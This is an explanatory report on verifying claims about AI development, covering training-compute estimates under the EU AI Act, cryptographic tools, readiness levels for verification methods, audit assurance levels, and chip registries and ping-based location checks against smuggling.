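# Extending AI verification from training compute to chips, datacentres, model checkpoints and data pipelines

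## Training compute and the basic ideas of verification

AI verification means checking, with evidence that the checked party cannot easily fake, that a claim about AI development or use is true. The claim might come from a company reporting to a regulator, or from a state that has signed an agreement with a rival. A regime is a set of rules and the bodies and methods that check compliance with them. Arms control has had such regimes for decades, but AI has barely begun to develop them. Most of the rules on advanced AI that an outsider could hope to check are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Rules could also cover the chips that do the arithmetic, the datacentres that house them, the jobs they run, the saved copies of a model and the data used to train it.

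### What training compute is

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual shortcut for a large "dense" language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

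C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

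Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they actually reached. The Nvidia H100, a chip so common that analysts use it as a unit of capacity, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. In its worked example, the Commission assumes that chips can achieve half of this in practice. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 42 days for the example run. This method requires the chips' records rather than evidence of the model's size and data.

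Neither formula specifies which compute to count. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They exclude safety testing, experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. So even a perfect meter on every chip a company owns would not yield the legal figure, because someone would still have to identify which model each operation belonged to and what it was for.

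### Why regulators began with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power; a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Governments and owners can withhold chips, since a chip that one party is using is unavailable to everyone else. Chips also have published specifications, and inspectors can count them. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator can start with a small number of firms.

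The other ingredients of AI do badly on these tests. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) settle on compute by ruling out the alternatives. Electricity has so many other uses that a verifier could not account for all of it without intruding everywhere, and stored data and code take up so little space that they are easy to miss.

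There is a catch in this argument. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", and for hardware capacity that is a fair description. But they also note that the capacity of a cluster and the compute spent on a particular model are separate quantities. An inspector can walk up to a rack and count the chips. The training compute of a model is a statement about what some chips did in the past, and no count of chips will settle it. (How well that number tracks what a model can do is a further problem.)

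### A figure that developers report

In the EU, providers estimate their own training compute. The Commission's guidelines let a provider use any method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in the provider's own "best judgement". The provider should make the estimate before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how the provider reached it. A company whose honest estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 within the 30% margin.

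*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold with the reporting rules of US Executive Order 14110, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, and with the UK's voluntary testing arrangements. It found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

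The EU has since gained powers to investigate AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that they took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model may demand its source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Office still first requests information from the provider to check compliance, and may evaluate the model if that information is insufficient. It may also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks.

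Full access to the weights would let an official confirm P, the number of parameters, but not D, the number of training tokens. The compute figure depends just as heavily on D, so the official also needs training records, which the provider keeps. The evaluation unit was also thinly staffed, with 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, had reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the compute threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

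### Provers, verifiers and their tools

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes a claim about its own AI activity, and the verifier checks it. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body.

The prover and the verifier both have secrets to protect. A developer's model weights are worth stealing, and the verifier's tests can be sensitive too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model understands about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the questions can train the model to pass them. Much of the field's technical work therefore draws on cryptography, which offers ways to check a statement about data without handing the data over.

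A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public formula. Changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and a good formula makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Two parties can therefore check whether they have the same large file by comparing a few dozen characters.

A commitment is a published value, usually a hash of a secret mixed with random digits, that lets the secret's owner reveal it later but not alter it. A developer could commit to its training logs in March and open them to an inspector in September. The inspector could then confirm that the logs had not changed since March, but the commitment would not show whether they were accurate in the first place.

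A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the message was signed with that private key and has not been changed since.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually made by hardware with a protected key, about what a device is or what it is running. For instance, a chip might sign the hash of the program it has just loaded. The attestation is only as trustworthy as the key's protection, because an owner who extracts the key can sign any statement.

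A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. The prover and verifier both first read the program that will run the test on the model. The prover then supplies the model, the verifier supplies the test, and only the result comes out. Chipmakers sell this technology as "confidential computing", and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it.

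Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China, because its designers never had such an opponent in mind.

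### Five kinds of claim

How useful these tools are depends on the claim being made and on its object, meaning the thing the claim is about. The five objects that matter here are chips, datacentres, workloads (jobs run on AI chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests), checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and data pipelines (everything that selects, generates, filters and orders the training data). Comparing chips with checkpoints is most instructive, because a chip is in one place, while a checkpoint is a file that anyone holding it can copy.

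| Kind of claim | Example for a chip | Example for a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: this is the thing declared | This is the H100 with the serial number on the register | This is the model the developer registered in March |
| Quantity: there are this many | This hall contains 20,000 H100s | Three copies exist |
| Location: it is here | The chip is in this rack | A copy is on this server |
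| History: it was made this way | The chip came from the declared factory and batch | These weights came from training on 15 trillion declared tokens |
| Absence: there is nothing else | The owner has no other chips | Nobody has another copy |

A verifier can check in minutes whether two model checkpoints are the same by comparing their hashes. Chips are harder to identify, because two H100s look alike and someone can move a label from one to the other. A verifier would therefore want a key inside each chip that signs a challenge.

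Verifying location is more useful for chips than for checkpoints. A chip in Norway cannot also be in Texas. Showing that a checkpoint is on a server in Norway is simple but nearly worthless, because copies could be on any other server in the world. Quantity raises the same problem. Counting chips is tedious but informative, whereas the claim that three copies of a checkpoint exist is informative only if it means that there are no others, which makes it a claim of absence.

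Claims about the history of either object are hard to verify, because neither carries a full record of its past. A developer's compute figure is one such claim. "3.6 × 10^25 FLOP" describes how a file was produced, so to confirm it, a verifier has to reconstruct the events that produced the file.

### Why absence is the hardest

A verifier can confirm most claims by examining the thing in question, but to confirm that something does not exist, the verifier has to examine everywhere it might be. Auditors usually save work by checking a random sample, which can reveal false entries in a list but not missing ones. Suppose a company lists 10,000 chips and has misdescribed 1% of them. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry. If the company instead leaves 100 chips off the list, no sample from the list will include them, however large it is.

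Few factories can make AI chips, so a verifier who knew their total output could subtract every chip accounted for and roughly estimate how many remained. This method doesn't work for model checkpoints. Copying a checkpoint consumes nothing and leaves the original unchanged, so there is no total to subtract from.

Verifiers can get around this by checking how chips were used instead of looking for files. Training a large model, or serving it to millions of people, takes many chips. If a verifier can show what every large group of chips was doing, it can rule out a secret large-scale training run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and restrict it to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps only a few dozen chips, so compute accounting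 would not detect modest use of a stolen checkpoint.

Verifiers also need to find hidden machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised training runs and unauthorised datacentres as separate violations, and requires that a method detect either one before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Sastry and colleagues thought that most datacentres were easy to identify from above, but that some could be hidden underground or inside other industrial buildings. They noted that nobody had yet shown this could be done with an AI supercomputer.

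### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues turn this into a checklist. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier must then establish four things, which are easiest to follow using the earlier example of the 400-billion-parameter model.

1. Declared uses are accurate. Did the declared run, on the declared data, really produce these weights?
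2. Declared uses comply with the rules. A truthful declaration can still describe a violation, such as training on prohibited biological data or deploying a model without a required approval.
3. Known sites are fully accounted for. At the rate assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a year, and the declared run uses some 12% of that. What did the chips do for the other 88%?
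4. No hidden sites exist. This covers secret datacentres, and also the same capacity scattered over many small locations.

The four statements cover every large-scale use of compute. The first two cover uses the prover declared, and the other two cover undeclared uses, whether at sites the verifier knows about or at sites it does not. So if all four are true, no large-scale violation has taken place. In practice, a verifier will not be certain of any of them, and the methods for checking them range from ready for use to speculative.

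A prover who intends to cheat will pick the check most likely to fail. If a regime would catch a false declaration 95% of the time and a hidden datacentre 30% of the time, its real detection rate is about 30%, and spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would barely improve it. Judging a regime by its weakest check has one gap, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A prover could combine a small violation at a known site with another at a hidden one, each below the threshold for "large-scale". To address this, they suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, perhaps at half the level that the overall rule is meant to catch.

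Not every rule needs all four checks. A company that wants to prove it devoted a cluster to a particular project is making a positive claim, and the first check may be enough. A treaty under which states promise not to train models above some size depends entirely on showing that no such training took place, so it fails if any one of the four checks fails.

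## How to judge whether a verification method is ready

The drafters of a law or treaty need to know how mature a verification method is before they rely on it. Engineers often measure maturity with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-point scale that NASA devised for spacecraft technology. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle; at level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work; at level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions; and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use.

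Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four tiers based on these levels. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement.

| Tier | TRL | Ansari's definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' billing records; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Software that estimates a chip's location; a chip registry |
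| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations; cryptographic proof of training; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

Six mechanisms appear in two tiers, because an easy version of a mechanism can be much closer to deployment than a demanding one. Counting those six twice, eight entries are deployable now, seven are near-term, eight require R&D and three are speculative. The deployable-now tier consists mostly of monitoring and of administrative controls that governments and cloud companies already use. Of the six mechanisms classed as verification, only physical inspection is in this tier.

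Verification is least ready for treaties. Ansari identifies six core mechanisms for verifying a multilateral treaty. Physical inspection can be deployed now, and control of the chipmaking supply chain is feasible in the near term. The other four require research and development: on-chip counting of operations, proof of training, hardware off-switches, and a tamper-proof "guarantee processor" that sits beside each AI chip and records what it does.

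Ansari takes the timeline for on-chip mechanisms from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to six to eight or more. Work that began when the paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

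The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and classified projects may be further ahead. The bar for the top tier is also low, since a functional prototype qualifies. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, but notes that no published study has measured how often it misclassifies other computing as AI training. Without that error rate, a regulator could install the meters and still not know how to interpret a reading.

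### What a prototype leaves open

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses the viability, cost-effectiveness and practical requirements of location checks. Other verification methods need the same assessment, starting with who might try to defeat them.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting will mostly attack through software, which security features like those on existing high-end chips can in principle deal with. A well-resourced criminal group might also attack individual devices physically, using commercially available equipment. A state has specialist laboratories, but taking chips apart one by one does not scale to thousands. The greater danger from a state is tampering at the design stage or in the factory, which could compromise an entire production run. Ansari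 concludes that hardware need not be tamper-proof, provided that evasion costs companies and criminal groups more than compliance and that tampering by states leaves traces inspectors can find.

The best evidence on whether a verification method is ready comes from people trying hard to break it. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes fitting verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, to test three claims. An independent "red team" of attackers sets the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and the results are to be published even if they are bad. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that Lucid's testbed is now operating and that Amodo is building its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Both installations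 are small, and a real adversary would have more time. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a state could build a replica of the verification system, rehearse attacks on it in secret and use only the reliable ones.

A method can also fail by revealing too much to the verifier. Cankaya assumes that the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data, because the design is for rival states. The verifier's equipment must therefore leave the datacentre at least as secure as before. Network taps (devices that copy or hash the traffic between chips or servers) would send the verifier only hashes. The prover would keep the underlying data, and the two sides would agree in advance on the form of any other information the verifier learns.

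Readiness also depends on whether a method works with existing hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch had traced to the companies that own them. A mechanism that comes only with new chips would cover none of these 20.2 million at launch. Cankaya therefore wants equipment that engineers can add to existing datacentres within weeks or months. This equipment would still reach only the chips whose location the verifier knows.

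Cankaya expects a verification method to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 20,000 H100s costs $600 million, which gives a ceiling of $60 million and a target of $6 million. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but this is a poor guide to the cost of deployment, which includes equipping and guarding thousands of racks.

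Finally, someone will find a flaw after the method is in use. Software is usually easy to update, but Ansari notes that some security hardware cannot switch to a new cryptographic algorithm, so the owner has to replace the hardware if the old algorithm fails. One proposed off-switch stores the key for checking licences in permanent memory on the chip, so no update could revoke the matching private key if it leaked. A regime that relies on such a device needs a fallback for the time between discovering a flaw and repairing it, which for chips could be years.

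### Misses and false alarms

Suppose that a fraction f of a prover's records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each record checked has a chance of 1 − f of being true, so the chance that all n are true is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In the earlier example, 300 checks on a list with 1% false entries give P = 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. To keep a 95% chance of detection, n has to be about 3/f, so the verifier needs 3,000 samples if 0.1% of the records are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are. If a cheater needs only one false record in a million, 300 samples have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

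The formula assumes that the check detects every false record in the sample. If it detects only half of them, 300 samples give a 78% chance of detection, and getting back to 95% takes twice as many. If a cheater has found a kind of falsehood that the check never detects, no sample is large enough. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well the check detects deliberate cheating.

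The same arithmetic applies to repeated checks. If a method has a 1% chance each day of detecting a continuing violation, and the days are independent, it has about a 95% chance of detecting the violation within 300 days. But if the violation is a 42-day training run, the chance of detecting it before it ends is only 34%.

False alarms can also make a method impractical, even when they are rare. A check that wrongly flags 0.01% of honest workloads would produce about 100 false alarms a day if it screened a million workloads daily. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions a day even if it samples sparsely. If there were also one real violation a day, and the check caught it 95% of the time, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Investigators could run a second, independent test on every alarm. If that test wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, about one a day would remain.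 But if it also caught 95% of real violations, the two tests together would catch only about 90%.

Someone then has to work out what caused each remaining alarm. A hash mismatch may indicate cheating, but it could also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or software misjudging an unusual case. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts "malfunction" as an answer, cheaters can use that as an excuse. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms and their causes, and agreeing on a procedure under which the prover discloses more at each step until the cause is clear.

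### When a modest chance of detection is enough

No method catches everything, and for many purposes none has to. Cankaya borrows an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. Cheating is deterred when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. If being caught costs ten times what the cheater stands to gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. If it costs half the gain, even certain detection will not deter.

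In this condition, p must be the probability that the verifier both detects the violation and can show it was deliberate. If a system raises an alarm for 95% of violations, but the cheater can pass off nine in ten of those alarms as malfunctions, the effective p is 9.5%, and a penalty of ten times the gain no longer deters cheating.

The penalty for being caught, C, depends on the regime rather than the technology. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a large company's global turnover. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine is 1.5% of turnover, and any violation worth more than that would still be profitable, leaving aside damage to reputation and lost market access. The same method with the same error rates could be adequate under a treaty whose members would respond to cheating by abandoning restraint themselves.

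The condition offers no protection against a party that does not mind being caught, or that expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond. It also depends on G, which outsiders can only guess. Still, verification between rivals looks more feasible under this condition than under a demand for perfect security, because a covert adversary must evade every method the verifier uses, every time.

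### Assurance levels for whole companies

A regulator often wants an overall judgement of a company, based on many methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of this kind can provide. The dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

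| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for weeks to a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months examining internal records, sampling logs and interviewing staff | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
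| AAL-3, high | Monitor for years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

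Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they largely assume that the company is not lying. AAL-4 drops that assumption and is meant to be "treaty-grade", but three problems prevent it from being achieved yet. First, auditors have to know that nobody has withheld anything important, even though some of the most consequential acts are tiny, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying model weights out of a datacentre on a USB stick. Second, the information auditors most need is often what the company most needs to protect. Confidential computing could help, but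 trials to date have used only small models that were not in commercial service. Third, a finding can go out of date almost at once, so monitoring has to be continuous. Placing auditors permanently inside the company, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, would help with that now.

Late 2027 looks optimistic for an AAL-4 audit, given Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years. Part of the difference is scope. Ansari's figure includes time to design new chips and for them to spread, while an AAL-4 audit covers one company and can also use inspectors, rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on a sample of chips. But AAL-4 also calls for hardware attestation and cryptographic records of how models were produced, and Ansari rates the versions that could withstand a state as requiring R&D.

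Audits have gained political support. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Claim, method and adversary

Readiness depends on the particular claim, method and adversary, so it makes little sense to call an object such as a chip or datacentre verifiable or unverifiable without specifying all three.

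Whether a method is ready depends on the claim it has to verify, even when the hardware is the same. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what datacentres compute. Narrow claims are often easier to verify. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as tractable with current methods. The compute threshold a policy sets also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold below which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they find that the search for hidden datacentres breaks down first as the threshold falls.

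One claim can have both a ready verification method and an unready one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of R&D, but argued that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared datacentres immediately, while remote location checks would probably need chips that protect their keys better.

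Whether a method is ready depends partly on whether the operator will try to evade it. Workload classifiers, which are meant to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody had systematically tested them on workloads disguised as something else. Ansari therefore rates them deployable now where the operator cooperates and only near-term where it does not.

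A useful assessment has to start with a precise claim. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, accordingly look at how to turn broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims before they compare ways of verifying them. A method deserves the grade "deployable now", for a given claim and adversary, when there is evidence to answer eight questions:

1. **Claim.** What exactly would the method confirm, about which object, above what size and over what period?
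2. **Adversary.** Has an independent team with comparable skills and resources attacked the complete system, and what did it find?
3. **Detection.** How likely is the method to catch the smallest violation that matters, early enough for a response?
4. **False alarms.** How many would there be at full scale, and how would the two sides settle what caused each one?
5. **Confidentiality.** What does the verifier learn, and does its equipment create a new way to steal secrets?
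6. **Coverage.** What share of the hardware or files already in existence can the method reach, and what deals with the rest?
7. **Cost.** Can the prover and verifier afford it at full scale, with installation, guarding and staff included?
8. **Repair.** If someone breaks the method, how long will the fix take in the field, and what does the regime rely on until then?

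## Chips: identity, ownership and location

Most of the practical work on verifying claims about chips is a response to smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of CSET's study of chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is equal to about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

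The estimate of how many chips are smuggled is uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total, and researchers use statistical models to guess the rest. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, but if 90% does, it is ten times the known amount.

Few people now dispute that AI chips are being smuggled. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). By December 2026 he was telling a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data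 to map the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### How to identify a chip

The simplest identifier is a serial number, printed on the part or readable by software. This is enough for an inventory if the owner is honest, but anyone can copy the number onto another part or write a program that reports a false one.

A private key is much harder to copy. During manufacture, the chip's designer has the key burned into fuses inside the chip, which nobody can reset. The designer also signs a certificate linking the matching public key to the chip's serial number. To identify the chip later, a verifier sends it a random number to sign and checks the signature against the certificate. The number has to be new each time, or the owner could replay an old signature.

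James Petrie, a compute security expert, told Transformer that recent Nvidia chips contain such a key. A software update could therefore extend identity checks to many chips already in use.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that lets a chip generate its key from small, random manufacturing differences between chips instead of storing it. The circuit turns these differences into a string of bits, for example by recording whether each of several thousand memory cells settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The chip derives its key from this string each time it needs one, so an attacker who opens a chip that is switched off finds no stored key. The bits vary a little with temperature and age, so the chip needs error correction to get the same key every time.

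*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising a chip by its hardware characteristics rather than by a key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but even a test with 300 correct matches out of 300 would be compatible with a 1% error rate. Confirming that a chip is the one its owner says it is takes one comparison, whereas identifying an unknown chip among 20 million takes 20 million comparisons. At that scale, a false-match rate of one in a million would produce about 20 wrong candidates.

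### A registry from factory to destruction

An identifier is of little use until someone keeps a list. The think tank IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a central registry that might record each chip's identifier, the company that bought it and where it is deployed. To follow a chip through its whole life, the registry would need an entry at each of these points:

1. **Manufacture.** The designer enters every chip that passes its final test, along with its public key.
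2. **Assembly.** The server maker records which chips went into which server.
3. **Sale.** The seller and the buyer both confirm the transfer, and the buyer names the site where the chip will run.
4. **Operation.** The chip answers periodic checks, and the owner reports any move in advance.
5. **Repair and resale.** The repairer accounts for every part it removes, and any new owner takes over the entry.
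6. **Destruction.** An inspector or a certified recycler watches the chip being destroyed and closes the entry.

The last step is easy to neglect, but if the registry accepts an owner's word that a chip has been scrapped, a smuggler can explain a missing chip by reporting it broken.

A registry that starts at the factory also makes missing chips easier to detect. When a company supplies its own list of chips, sampling from that list can't reveal the ones it left off. In a factory registry, the designer enters each chip before any owner has it, so a smuggled chip is still listed at a site where it can't be found. Random checks can detect these false entries. If 2% of the entries are false, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

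Mobile phone networks already do something similar, as IAPS points out. Every phone has a unique number, which it sends when it registers with a network, and the network rejects phones reported stolen. But a phone isn't much use without a network, whereas AI chips can train a model in a building with no outside connection.

A chip registry is realistic because there are few manufacturers. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading designs. The records of a few companies would cover most advanced chips from the time they are made. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older tracking method that was expensive and open to abuse, in which employees watched over a production run and followed the crates to their destination.

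Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. A registry based on US designers' records would also leave out chips designed in China by companies such as Huawei and Cambricon. This omission matters little for enforcing US export controls, but verifying a treaty that limited China's total computing power would require the Chinese manufacturers' records too.

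### How a ping-based check works

The registry says where a chip should be, and the verifier then needs a way to find out whether it is there. IAPS compares three families of methods:

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The chip works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3–100 m | A cheat can fake the signals for about $200, and reception is unreliable inside datacentres |
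| Network surroundings | The chip reports nearby phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses | About 50–500 m in good conditions | It relies on insecure infrastructure and typically needs an added antenna |
| Signal delay, or "ping" | Servers in known places time the chip's replies | About 10–1,000 km | It is coarse and needs a network of secure servers |

IAPS prefers the least precise of the three because it is the hardest to fake. The first two depend on signals or reports that a cheat can falsify, while a ping-based check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps:

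1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

If T is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

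d ≤ v × T / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much less, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and signing takes time. Every extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum.

Suppose the registry lists a chip as being in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it, but it doesn't show which country in the region the chip is in. Ruling out China is harder from a landmark in Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. The reply would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds,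 and the signing alone could take longer than that.

A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because its owner cannot speed up the reply beyond the physical limit. The owner can delay a reply, though, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is not strong evidence that the chip is far away. If the reply is slow or never comes, the chip might be in China, or it might be switched off, broken or on a congested network. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were offline on a given day, about 200,000 would fail to reply, and investigators would have to find out why.

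IAPS warns that a private fibre line without the usual congestion can be faster than expected, so a verifier can't safely tighten the estimate by assuming typical internet speeds if the smuggler is well equipped. If ordinary traffic covered only 100 km per millisecond, for example, a reply in 10 milliseconds would suggest a distance of at most 500 km, but the true distance could be greater. Even the figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air cover almost 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the maximum for a 10-millisecond reply to about 1,500 km.

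IAPS thinks a way to show that a chip is outside a restricted country is probably worth building into chips as soon as possible. It treats locating any chip anywhere as a separate problem with several unresolved issues.

Neither would show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. Rules on remote use therefore need evidence about customers, and rules on what a chip computes need other methods, such as counting operations on the chip.

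### CSET's comparison of methods

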